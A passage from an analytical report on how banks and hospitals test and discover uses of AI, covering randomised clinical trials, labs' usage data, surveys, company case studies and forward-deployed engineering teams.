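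However, AI can reduce defaults by rejecting more people, including many who would have repaid. The bank should therefore compare its profit across all applicants and count the rejections in each group. The bank could also approve a small random sample of the applicants the AI would reject, to find out whether it is rejecting the right people. This costs money because some of them will default, but old records can't provide the same information. A trial during an economic boom may also be a poor guide to lending in a recession.

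Fraud detection is harder to test because criminals adapt. An AI system might catch a new kind of fake invoice for three months, until the senders change the wording. The bank's trial results would then be out of date even if the model hadn't changed. Until customers complain, the bank also can't count the frauds that both its staff and the AI missed.

Investment returns depend so heavily on luck that it is hard to test whether AI advice improves them. Suppose an AI system picks shares that beat the market by one percentage point a year on average, but the gap typically varies by five points from year to year. A bank would need about 96 years of results for the average gain to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Giving the same shares to 10,000 randomly chosen clients wouldn't help, because they would all get the same returns. A trial could more easily measure whether clients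 pay lower fees or avoid risks they can't afford.

Testing the system on past share prices is faster, but the model's training data may include what happened next. Microsoft had the same worry about its medical cases, so it held back the 56 most recent ones, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. A bank could hold back recent prices too, but they would cover only a short period.

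Banks also have less reason than hospitals to publish what they learn. Penda's first study needed approval from an ethics committee and Kenya's health ministry, and the later trial appeared in a public registry. PATH, a global health charity, sponsored that trial with money from the Gates Foundation, and neither loses anything if a rival clinic copies the tool. A bank can usually test AI on its own fraud alerts without registering the test, and it has reason to hide a good result from competitors. Financial firms are therefore likely to keep their most informative experiments private.

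### What trials add to trying things out

Informal experiments can reveal faults in a tool before a trial measures whether it helps. Penda's staff learned from using the tool that its warnings came too late and too often. A randomised trial of the early version would have taken months and might have shown only that the tool didn't help, without explaining why, so it made sense to fix the warnings before running the trial.

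But once a tool seems to work, informal evidence tends to be too favourable. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home if a yellow light hadn't prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri finds the advice helpful only about half the time, but any manager would remember the baby and be less likely to hear about an officer who spent two minutes on a pointless warning and missed something else.

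Randomisation prevents the bias that arises because keen users differ from everyone else. When Penda's officers had to click a button to get advice, they clicked in 60% of visits. Comparing those visits with the other 40% could have been misleading, because officers may click when they are unsure, which would make the tool look bad, or when they have plenty of time, which would make it look good. Randomisation removes both biases, although with few clinics the groups can still differ by chance, as they did in Kenya.

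A firm that chooses its measure of success in advance also protects itself from wishful thinking. If a hospital tests a worthless tool on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears significant. If Agweyu and colleagues had picked their outcome afterwards, they could have announced a success on the quality of notes or the cost of antibiotics. Because they had chosen treatment failure as their measure in advance, they had to report that AI didn't reduce it.

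Small checks can also miss rare harms. Before the first large study, Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen responses from the early tool and found no harmful ones. In the later trial, the panel put 1.1% of red warnings in its worst category. The two reviews covered different versions of the tool and different kinds of response, so the true rates may have differed. But if 1.1% of responses were harmful, a random check of 100 would find none about a third of the time.

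Published failures save other people from repeating them. A hospital in Uganda that is considering a similar tool now knows not to expect a large fall in treatment failures, and can decide whether better notes are worth the effort. Publishing failures also helps with false finds, because someone who sees only the successes doesn't know how many attempts were made.

Controlled trials take time. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published their main result in January 2026. The Kenyan trial took only 12 weeks of enrolment and two weeks of follow-up, but its results came out almost 11 months later. Much of that delay is avoidable. Labs that help pay for trials could ask researchers to post the main result within weeks.

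Trials of uncommon outcomes will remain slow if a single provider runs them. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the Kenyan trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many would take more than three years at the trial's rate. About 230 clinics of the same size could do it in 12 weeks.

One clinic can discover a use, but it may take hundreds to find out whether the use helps patients, which is a reason for broad access that Mollick doesn't give. The clinics would have to agree on what to measure and pool their results, and clinics with separate subscriptions won't do that unless someone organizes it. A lab that releases a model in stages could help by choosing at random which hospitals get it first. Every hospital would have the same chance of early access, and those still waiting would be the comparison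 group.

### The objection that trials test old models

A frontier lab could reply that trials are pointless if it replaces its models every few months. By July 2025, when Korom and colleagues described the first Penda study, OpenAI had already released stronger models than GPT-4o. The results of the randomised trial came almost a year later, so a clinic that waited for them would have learned about a model it no longer wanted to use.

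The objection is strongest when a trial fails because the AI gave bad advice. If a 2023 model missed half of all drug interactions, that is hardly a reason to reject a 2026 model. A firm should treat a negative result as a reason to repeat the trial with the new model.

It is weaker when the difficulty is getting staff to act on the model's advice. Officers in the Kenyan trial followed only 19.5% of the red warnings in full and ignored 23.2%, and the expert panel thought their decisions about the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases. Since 92% of those warnings were already mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, a better model couldn't improve them much. It might have detected problems that GPT-4o missed, but officers would still have had to act on its advice. The trial's findings about how busy staff respond to warnings will probably still apply after several generations of models.

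Newer versions also don't always improve on the outcome that matters, such as catching more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in the Swedish trial with a later one, on old mammograms from Norway. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that radiologists read as clear, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

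Developers can also build tools so that the model is easy to replace. Penda wrote its instructions for a general model and can switch to another one. Microsoft tried MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors, with models from several companies, and it improved the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. That suggests a good process can carry over from one model to another, at least in a simulation.

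After a full trial of one version of an AI model, a hospital could test each replacement on stored cases, as a bank could with old loan files. The hospital could also keep a small randomised comparison running to see whether staff still check the AI's work. If they do, and the new model does at least as well on the stored cases, the original trial's result remains a reasonable guide.

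## Usage records and surveys: what firms have found and what labs can see

Controlled trials cover only a few workplaces, whereas labs have records of millions of messages from business customers. Those records can show what firms have tried, but they seldom show whether it worked. Researchers can ask about results in surveys and interviews, though the people who answer often have to guess.

### Growing use of the strongest models

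OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines how businesses use the company's large reasoning models, which people typically choose for harder and longer problems. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the data came from users of ChatGPT Business, a self-service plan, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which firms buy by contract. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for these models and 1.4-fold for all models. If a typical user sent 100 requests a week in April, 10 of them to a reasoning model, that user would send 140 in November, 35 of them to a reasoning model.

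OpenAI released three families of models in that time, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September, and business users evidently adopted them within months. This is some evidence that releasing models promptly leads businesses to use them promptly. It is weaker evidence that businesses are discovering new uses, because a clerk who uses a better model for the same monthly report adds as many requests to the total as one who has found a new use for it. Requests would also rise if OpenAI made the stronger models the default or let subscribers use them more often.

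Engineers and IT staff used the reasoning models more than administrative or sales staff, but the differences may not be large. The share of messages sent to these models was 1.18 times as high for the average user in a research department as for the average business user. If the average business user sent them 25% of their messages, the average research user would send about 30%.

### What OpenAI could have predicted

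Mokski and Sarkar also compared the growth in use with results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Experts wrote its tasks, which cover 44 occupations in nine sectors and ask for work products such as documents, spreadsheets and slides. *GDPval* (2025) made 220 of the tasks public, along with an automated grading service. Across 19 kinds of department, the reasoning models' share of use tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the test, with a correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

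This counts against the premise that labs lack sector knowledge. OpenAI can run GDPval before it releases a model, so if the scores help predict which departments will use the model more, the lab knows something about the model's uses before any customer has tried it. OpenAI also didn't need customers' experiments to learn this, because it could ask experts to write down typical tasks from their jobs.

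The evidence for such a link is thin, though. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments. With 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 15% of the time. Mokski and Sarkar write only that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage".

GDPval also consists of self-contained tasks that somebody already does. Such a test suits a task like writing a payment reminder better than it suits reorganising the whole process of collecting invoices, as one of the companies studied at INSEAD did. So OpenAI can probably forecast where a model will help with existing tasks much better than it can forecast which new ways of working will be valuable. It has not always been able to forecast even where a model will help with existing tasks. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026),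 OpenAI's finance chief, recalls that the company launched ChatGPT to find out what people would do with it, and that they used it on a scale "no one predicted".

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, criticises the benchmark GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy instead of by where the strongest models will matter most. SemiAnalysis's own test has 206 tasks, written with 14 specialised data suppliers. It includes finance and quantitative trading, but its only field close to medicine is biology, so a lab that relied on it would learn much more about trading than about hospital care.

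### What business customers use AI for

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of business use. OpenAI staff and two academics paid by the company wrote this study of ChatGPT Enterprise. They measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that already had the product in June 2025. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers, which is consistent with firms continuing to find uses long after they get access.

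The most common uses of ChatGPT were writing, communication and pulling information together, all of which a lab could have guessed. People also used it for many other tasks, including planning, data analysis, legal and regulatory work, and finance. OpenAI found that only a tenth of messages from firms' finance departments concerned analysis and calculation.

Some customers now give AI much longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examined the use of Codex, one of OpenAI's agents. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly Codex users in legal departments grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Legal departments probably had very few users at the start, but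 Codex was built for programmers, so its spread to lawyers is a fair example of customers finding a new use for a product.

The same publication ranks eight industries by how they use OpenAI's products. Finance and insurance came second for adopting ChatGPT but last for how intensively customers used it. Banks may have bought access for many people who rarely need it, or their heaviest users may have moved to other tools, but the rankings don't show whether either explanation is right. Healthcare came seventh for ChatGPT adoption and sixth for intensity, Codex adoption and API use. A hospital that uses a rival's model, or a specialised product for reading scans, may not appear in the rankings.

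Anthropic publishes a similar record, the Anthropic Economic Index, which it last updated in June 2026. It tracks how people use Claude in every American state and in hundreds of occupations, and whether they work with Claude or delegate the task to it. This matters in a hospital because a doctor who drafts a letter with Claude will probably notice more errors than one who delegates the whole letter. But occupations are only a rough guide to industries. Accountants work for hospitals as well as banks, so a count of accounting tasks doesn't show which of the two has found a good use for AI.

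Releasing a product doesn't lead to equal use. Chatterji and colleagues found that the American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more on research. Some of the companies counted as non-adopters may use other labs' products, so the true differences could be bigger or smaller. If big companies adopt new models faster, a lab that wants to hear from small banks and rural clinics will have to do more than release a model.

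### What a lab can learn from one message

OpenAI presents learning from customers as part of its business. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists "real-world feedback, and visibility into demand" among the benefits of more people using its models, and its *The work now within reach* adds that customers' needs help guide its research. What OpenAI can learn depends on its contracts and its privacy protections for customers.

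Suppose a hospital pharmacist starts pasting a patient's admission and discharge medicine lists into ChatGPT Enterprise and asking for the differences. OpenAI's account records show which customer is active and how much text the model produced. If the hospital has provided job titles, software can place the pharmacist in a broad category of workers. A classifier then matches the message to a work task from a list. OpenAI's researchers see only aggregate figures, such as the share of that group's messages that involve comparing documents. Chatterji and colleagues worked this way, without reading individual customers' messages.

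Business contracts commonly bar a lab from training on customers' data, and Mollick passes this assurance on to company lawyers. If the pharmacist corrects a mistake, the lab can't use the correction to train its next model. But these contracts can still allow a lab to count messages by topic, and OpenAI's studies show that it classifies and counts business messages. If OpenAI saw many questions about medicines, it could ask pharmacists to write test tasks and train the next model to do better on them. The hospital's experiment would then help improve the model without the lab training on the hospital's data.

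Limits on how long a lab may keep messages also restrict what it can learn from them. If a lab has to delete messages after 30 days, its software can classify them in that time, but researchers who think of a better category a year later can't go back and look for it. OpenAI's task classifier covers messages only from 30 October 2025 onward, so Chatterji and colleagues could study the tasks of only 973 organisations, although they had data on workers' roles for 1,764. A contract that allowed no storage could leave a lab with little more than the volume of use.

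The classifier's fixed list of tasks also makes new uses hard to discover. The pharmacist may have invented a valuable safety check, but the classifier will record it as another document comparison. Software that groups similar messages without a fixed list could do better, and might reveal that hundreds of hospitals are comparing lists of medicines. But to protect privacy, it would probably have to hide any group of messages from only one or two customers. New uses start in groups that small, so a lab would tend to notice a use only after it had spread.

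API use is even harder to interpret, because a hospital's software sends the request and the lab may not know which employee wanted the answer or whether anyone read it.

If the lab wants to know whether the pharmacist's check works, it needs information that only the hospital can provide:

| Source of information | What the lab could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | The hospital is using the model more | What staff are doing with it |
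| Job titles | Pharmacists are among the heaviest users | What they have found it good for |
| Task classifier | Many of their messages compare documents | That this is a new safety check |
| Repeat use | Pharmacists do it every day | Whether they catch more errors |
| Interviews | Why they do it, and what annoys them | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| The hospital's records of drug errors | Errors have fallen since the check began | Whether the check caused the fall |

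A lab can collect the first four from its own systems at almost no cost per customer. The others require the hospital's cooperation, and the last also requires a comparison group to establish cause. Labs will otherwise know most about whatever is easiest to count, so they have a practical reason to offer early access in exchange for results, perhaps by asking a few dozen hospitals to count errors before and after they start.

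Labs can also give information to firms. OpenAI offers its enterprise customers a comparison of their use with other organisations'. A bank that saw its staff using AI less than its rivals' staff might ask why, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the rivals were benefiting.

### Heavy use and good results

Usage volume can rise because a model is doing badly. A hospital that needs 1,000 discharge summaries will send 1,000 requests to a model that produces a usable summary on the first attempt, but 3,000 to a model that needs three attempts. OpenAI accepts that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth much more than a long one.

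OpenAI nevertheless uses tokens to define "frontier firms", the tenth of its customers that generate the most tokens per active user each month. In June 2026 they generated 8.3 times as many as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Both groups had the same models, so the gap suggests, as the start-up experiment did, that access alone doesn't determine what firms do with AI. But OpenAI selects the top tenth each month by the same measure it reports, so there will always be a gap. Agents also produce far more text than chats do, and Codex accounted for 64% of the two products' enterprise output in June. Much of the widening may reflect a minority of firms switching to agents, whether or not the agents' work was any good.

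The most obvious check would be to compare firms' use of AI with their revenue. In *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, Fortune journalist Forlini (2026) points to a small table in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, in which firms' use of ChatGPT per person had no significant relationship with their revenue per employee. Because the revenue figures date from before the firms adopted ChatGPT, they can show whether firms that already earned more per employee went on to use AI more heavily, which they apparently didn't, but not whether AI raised anyone's revenue. Forlini reasonably asks why OpenAI didn't also look at revenue afterwards, since it had already matched its customers to their accounts. Even that comparison would have to allow for the possibility that growing firms have more to spend on AI.

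Repeat use is a better sign of value than volume. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) looked at people who used AI for tasks outside their normal occupation, and at which of those tasks became a regular part of their work. Some lasted better than others. Tracking repeat use should weed out uses that disappoint people immediately, but not harmful uses that feel helpful. For example, doctors who keep using a note-writing tool that occasionally omits an allergy would still count as repeat users.

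The most frequent uses of AI may not be the most important ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions of research work and found that data analysis made up about a third of those on Claude. Scientists who answered a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results. Claude may be less useful for those activities, or scientists may not have worked out how to use it for them. A lab that only counted sessions would have seen strong demand for data analysis and might have improved that further.

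Labs can observe results directly only in their own offices. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, could compare staff's use of AI with the code they produced, the sales they closed and the contracts they processed. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. They also found a bottleneck that would have looked like success in usage records alone. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

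That finding matters for hospitals and banks, where someone is supposed to check the output. But a lab's staff are unusual users. In a typical week, 95% of OpenAI's employees use plugins, which connect an agent to a company's data and tools, compared with 9% of active users at typical firms. Counting the contracts a lab processes also doesn't show how many loans go bad when a bank processes its loans the same way.

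### What people inside firms report

Surveys can reach firms that don't use a given lab's products, or that have tried AI and given up. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that people may misremember or misreport their use. A survey's size can also be misleading. For OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), researchers surveyed 9,000 workers, according to LeadDev, but they came from almost 100 enterprises. The sample is therefore much smaller for learning what makes some firms better at using AI than for learning how workers feel about it.

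Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, contrasts that figure with the 37% of companies that see a benefit in their profits. The first is a share of employees and the second is a share of companies. They could both be accurate if employees saved time but didn't use it for work that raised profits.

Executives describe a similar gap. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), an Axios report, recounts a private dinner where heads of human resources debated whether individual use of AI can turn into gains for a whole organisation. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had got for it. Others thought they might need to redesign entire workflows. This is a handful of people at one dinner, and the consultants Peck quotes make money from companies that feel lost. OpenAI likewise attributes firms' slow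 progress to how they build and run agents, not to the models' intelligence, but it does so in an announcement of a product for building and running agents. The consultants and OpenAI could be right despite their commercial interests.

Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who argues that AI has had no financial payoff for large American companies outside technology. Revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. This is a reason to doubt that firms have already found many transformative uses, but it is weaker evidence that AI has done nothing, because other costs could have risen while AI saved money, and nobody knows what margins would have been without it.

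MIT's interviews are more informative about what firms tried. Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah led a study of more than twenty companies, mostly large employers, in healthcare, finance and real estate, retail, and manufacturing. They asked technical leaders, managers and workers which tasks they gave to generative AI, which projects grew or faded, and what training people needed. Besides the tedious bottlenecks mentioned earlier, firms used AI for two common problems. One, which Armstrong and Shah call the "cafeteria problem", is that an employee has to consult experts from several fields. AI predicts what those experts would say from what they have written before. The other is the learning curve, where AI helps novices work as if they had more experience.

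Using AI to predict an expert's advice or to help a novice is riskier in a hospital than in a shop. A model that predicts a kidney specialist's advice from old notes will be most useful when the specialist is busy, which is also when the specialist is least likely to check the prediction. Similarly, a novice who needs help to write a treatment plan can't easily tell whether the plan is good.

The projects that had got furthest tended to address problems the company had been trying to solve before generative AI existed, combine AI with other technology, and have support and feedback from experts close to the work. This supports the view that firms have knowledge that labs need. It fits less well with the idea that firms should let staff try anything and see what emerges. If the best projects start from old problems, a lab could learn a lot without releasing anything, by asking fifty hospitals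 what they have been failing to fix for ten years.

MIT's evidence has limits. Companies decided which projects to describe, and people prefer talking about successes. Google helped fund the work. Armstrong and Shah also found that when individual workers start using AI on their own, the benefits vary so widely that they are hard to measure. Projects led by management may therefore look more successful partly because managers keep better records of them.

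Anthropic's more recent interviews share some of these problems. It conducted 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude, so at least 50 of those firms had only one interview. A chief technology officer and a nurse may give very different accounts of the same tool. The sample also left out firms that had tried Claude and dropped it, which would have been the best source on uses that didn't work. Still, the interviewees were willing to tell Anthropic things that a lab would be unlikely to advertise. They reported few layoffs, but also less hiring.

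Mollick's anecdotes about small, enormously productive teams at a bank and other companies are even weaker evidence, but his explanation is worth considering because it can be tested. He argues that AI is still a "single-player" technology, in which one person works with one model or directs many agents, while most organisations depend on people working together. If he is right, a person with a chatbot will find uses within their own job, but rarely one that needs three departments to agree. The Copilot experiment is consistent with this, since workers spent less time on email but not in meetings.

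Neely (2026) argues in *Ten thousand AI accounts is not an AI strategy* that one capable person can use AI to cut costs without anyone else changing how they work, but that doing more or better work with the same staff takes agreed roles and redesigned processes. If firms solve only the easier problem, they can count only on lower costs. A hospital, for example, would find ways to write notes with fewer staff long before it found ways to reduce how many patients have to return, even if the second would be worth far more.

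Labs are trying to fill the gap with products for groups. Mollick's team used one that puts Claude into its group chat, and found that Claude followed everyone's instructions and produced a lot of material because its role was unclear. He and Lilach Mollick distinguish between adding an AI model to a team as a participant and giving people shared tools to work through. Those tools include skills, which are packages of instructions like those Yahoo wrote for its agents. In OpenAI's records, 19% of active users at frontier firms use skills each week, compared with 3% at typical firms. If Mollick is right, firms that share more skills should find more uses that cross departments. Labs could test this by helping some customers write skills and comparing them with other customers.

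Banks may also hold back because they fear liability, and better tools for groups wouldn't remove that fear. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck about banks that fear hacks, or having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. He said firms that see a risk of liability stop what they are doing. Such a bank already has access to a capable model. It might try more uses if the law made clear who pays for an agent's mistakes, but getting the next model six months earlier would make little difference.

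## Case reports: uses led by firms and uses led by developers

Case reports on individual companies sometimes show who had the idea for a use and what the firm tried and abandoned first, which usage records don't. Most come from the company itself or from the lab that sold it a model. Neither gains much by describing a failure, so published cases make both look better at finding uses than they are. We can still use them to compare uses that a bank or hospital found for itself with uses that a developer chose and built.

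### Bank of America looks for a simpler tool first

Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, says one of the biggest mistakes he sees, including at his own bank, is to "rush to AI as a solution" when ordinary rule-based software would do the job (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI in regulated industries*). The bank starts with what clients need and makes a "process inventory" of the steps behind their requests. Gopalkrishnan says it has decided against AI "plenty of times" because a mobile app or a fixed rule was better. Every AI project must also pass a review of 16 kinds of risk, including privacy, bias and the effect on staff.

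About 140 uses are now running. According to the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, they cost $400 million and produce $800 million in benefit, an average of roughly $2.9 million spent and $5.7 million gained per use. A few very large successes probably raise the average. Erica, the bank's virtual assistant, may be one of them. Gopalkrishnan says the bank would need 11,000 more people to answer calls without it. That estimate depends on how many customers who ask Erica for their balance would otherwise have phoned, and the bank has an obvious interest in a high figure. The bank plans to double its AI budget next year, so its caution doesn't come from a reluctance to spend.

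People who know a process well can say where AI is unnecessary, a benefit of firm-led search that Mollick doesn't emphasise. A lab would be a poor source of this advice because it charges for usage and earns nothing when a firm solves a problem with a fixed rule. The bank also runs open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on its own machines for simple sorting tasks, so the timing of a lab's next model release hardly matters for those tasks. It keeps proprietary models for harder reasoning.

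A process inventory lists what the bank already does. It should work well for finding steps to improve, but it could easily miss a use that is unlike anything the bank does now.

### JPMorgan's open-ended research

JPMorgan searched more widely. In 2018 it hired Manuela Veloso, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, to start an AI research team. In Evident's *Why AI research really matters* (2026), Veloso says she spent a few months listening to people in the bank's businesses before dividing the research into seven areas. The team grew to more than 100 people and produced nearly 40% of the papers published by the 50 banks that Evident tracks.

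Many of the team's solutions began as requests from the businesses, while others came from problems the researchers noticed themselves. The team tested its work, put it through peer review and then had to persuade business managers to adopt it. Veloso doesn't list the projects the team dropped, but she describes research as "navigating many dead ends to reach rare breakthroughs".

Veloso, who left the bank earlier in 2026, defends open-ended enquiry by comparing AI to electricity. In *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*, a Risk.net interview, she argues that nobody in electricity's early days could have conceived of the uses people now take for granted. That is a good reason to look beyond a list of existing processes, but a weak reason to expect customers to search for new uses. Manufacturers, not households, invented the electric refrigerator, and one of the most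 successful manufacturers, General Electric, also made equipment for power stations.

INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation* is less favourable to open-ended trials. It cites an MIT study in which 95% of investments in generative AI had produced no measurable return, and warns against a "10,000-flowers" approach, in which leaders let experiments run unchecked and hope a few succeed. It recommends choosing problems by how severe, frequent and widespread they are. But a high failure rate isn't a decisive objection to a search for rare breakthroughs. If 100 trials cost $1 million each and only five succeed, the programme still breaks even if those five are worth an average of $20 million each. Some of the 95% may also have produced returns that nobody measured.

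Cost is a bigger problem for firms that want to copy JPMorgan. According to the IMF's *AI's Reverberations across Finance* (2023), the bank was spending more than $15 billion a year on technology, and almost a fifth of its roughly 300,000 employees worked in it. A community bank can't pay a hundred researchers for years of failed experiments, no matter how early it gets the models.

A central team may also look for uses of AI in the wrong places. In Evident's *Interview with Ethan Mollick* (2024), Mollick complained that banks were handing AI to their IT departments, which "build the same four or five solutions every time". He wanted them to examine the work role by role, and mentioned that JPMorgan had assigned "AI whisperers" to senior executives to see how much of each job they could automate. Banks now seem to be moving that way. Evident reports that they are shifting responsibility for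 AI from central teams to the lines of business, and that they expect the academics they hire to publish less and build more.

### Two hospital programmes

Boston Children's Hospital first built a custom tool on OpenAI's models. John Brownstein, its chief innovation officer, says this let the hospital move quickly, "prove value in a secure environment" and set rules for governing AI. The hospital then became one of the first eight institutions to receive ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI (2026) launched in January. Brownstein describes the new product as a way to reach more clinical, research and administrative staff.

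A hospital that builds its own tool therefore risks seeing a developer sell something similar a year or two later. The work may still be worthwhile if it teaches the hospital what to ask of a supplier. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how Boston Children's measured the value of its custom tool, which uses the hospital kept, or whether it retired the tool. As The Decoder noted, the announcement also doesn't say how extensively the named hospitals use the product.

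Banner Health, a large American health system, built its own platform on Claude, which it buys through Amazon. In Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*, Banner's chief technology officer, Mike Reagin, says the models were "readily accessible" because Banner already used Amazon's service, and that the "real magic started" when staff refined their prompts. If he is right, Banner gained more from refining its prompts than from getting access to the models. But this is a supplier's success story, and Reagin's praise can't establish whether the platform reduced burnout.

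Penda Health's clinics in Kenya are still much better documented than either hospital, because Penda published its early design mistakes and took part in a randomised trial.

### Products that labs design

The labs have built tools for finance and healthcare without waiting for banks and hospitals to tell them what to build. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* presents ten ready-made agent templates. One assembles know-your-customer (KYC) files, which banks use to verify clients' identities. Others close a company's books each month or draft bankers' pitch presentations. Each template includes instructions and domain knowledge for the task, connections to data, and extra models for sub-tasks.

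Anthropic must therefore have learned some of what Mollick says labs don't know, at least about common tasks, but its knowledge was incomplete. The model it recommended at the time led a finance benchmark with a score of only 64.37%. One customer also reported finding "new use cases we didn't anticipate", so a firm can start its own search for uses with a ready-made product.

Shares of FactSet, which sells financial data, fell by as much as 8.1% after Anthropic announced the templates, and shares of its competitor Morningstar fell by more than 3%, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Both companies supply data to Claude's users, so investors apparently feared that Anthropic would take business from its own partners.

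In healthcare, Anthropic started with administrative work. Its Claude for Healthcare can help with prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Anthropic also suggests using it to appeal against denied claims and to sort messages from patients. An executive told Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* that these features were connectors to sources such as Medicare's coverage rules and the standard diagnosis codes, "not new models or even new products".

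It makes sense for a developer to begin there, because Medicare publishes its rules and thousands of hospitals fill in the same forms. Published rules are much easier for an outsider to learn than a ward's unwritten habits. But Anthropic offers the tool both to hospitals that write appeals and to insurers that review them, so it would earn money from both sides even if patients got the same treatment as before.

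OpenAI has gone further in collecting medical judgement. Over two years, more than 260 physicians in 60 countries reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs, or about 2,300 each, and OpenAI used their feedback in training. But a physician who only reads an answer can't notice problems such as the badly timed warnings that Penda found by using its tool in a clinic.

### Engineers inside the customer

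To learn how a particular workplace operates, labs send people to it. A forward deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation, finds out how staff do a job and builds software around it. The data-analysis company Palantir has long worked this way. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a new company, financed partly by investors, to do the same on a larger scale:

| | Ode with Anthropic | OpenAI Deployment Company |
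|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 May 2026; named in July | 11 May 2026 |
| Main partners | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Structure | Standalone company | OpenAI owns a majority and has control |
| Starting investment | Not in the launch announcement | More than $4 billion |
| Firms it agreed to buy | Fractional AI | Tomoro, then Northslope |
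| Engineers | About 100 | About 150 from Tomoro; hundreds with Northslope |

The terms for OpenAI's company come from OpenAI (2026), and those for the second purchase come from Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Hellman & Friedman (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* describe Ode.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks and regional health systems among the firms that could benefit from AI but lack the staff to build AI systems. In its example of a network of doctors' practices, engineers would sit down with the clinicians, who "know where time disappears in a shift", and build tools around what they learned. OpenAI's engineers will start by studying where AI could create the most value, then choose a few processes to work on with the customer's managers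 and staff. OpenAI expects to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to other organisations.

These plans are strong evidence that labs lack sector knowledge and are willing to pay for it. Some of the money is for selling, since Axios points out that labs find it harder to win customers on performance as their models become more alike. But a lab whose engineers watch a hospital pharmacist at work can also learn things it would never find in its usage records. The biggest labs no longer just let firms experiment and wait for the results.

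But embedded engineers are too few to replace firms' own experiments. If OpenAI's first 150 work in teams of three and each team spends six months with a customer, they could complete 100 projects a year. The venture's investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses, and reaching them all at that rate would take at least 20 years. More than a million businesses use OpenAI's products. Even 600 engineers could complete only 400 projects a year.

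Somebody therefore has to choose who gets help first, and ownership will probably influence the choice. Quartz (2026) reports that the first customers of Anthropic's venture will include companies its backers own. In Business Wire's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone Hellman Friedman and Goldman Sachs*, the head of Hellman & Friedman calls the near-term value to his firm's companies "substantial". A clinic chain owned by one of these backers may well get engineers before a public hospital with a more serious problem.

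The engineers also have a reason to recommend AI, usually from their own lab. Ode uses rival models when Claude can't do a job, but Fractional AI ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined Ode, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). Such a team seems unlikely to tell customers "plenty of times" that they don't need AI. A bank might get more neutral advice from a supplier that works with several labs. S&P Global, which sells financial data to 60,000 clients, also sends experts to help them use AI, though it hopes they will use its data.

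### Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model

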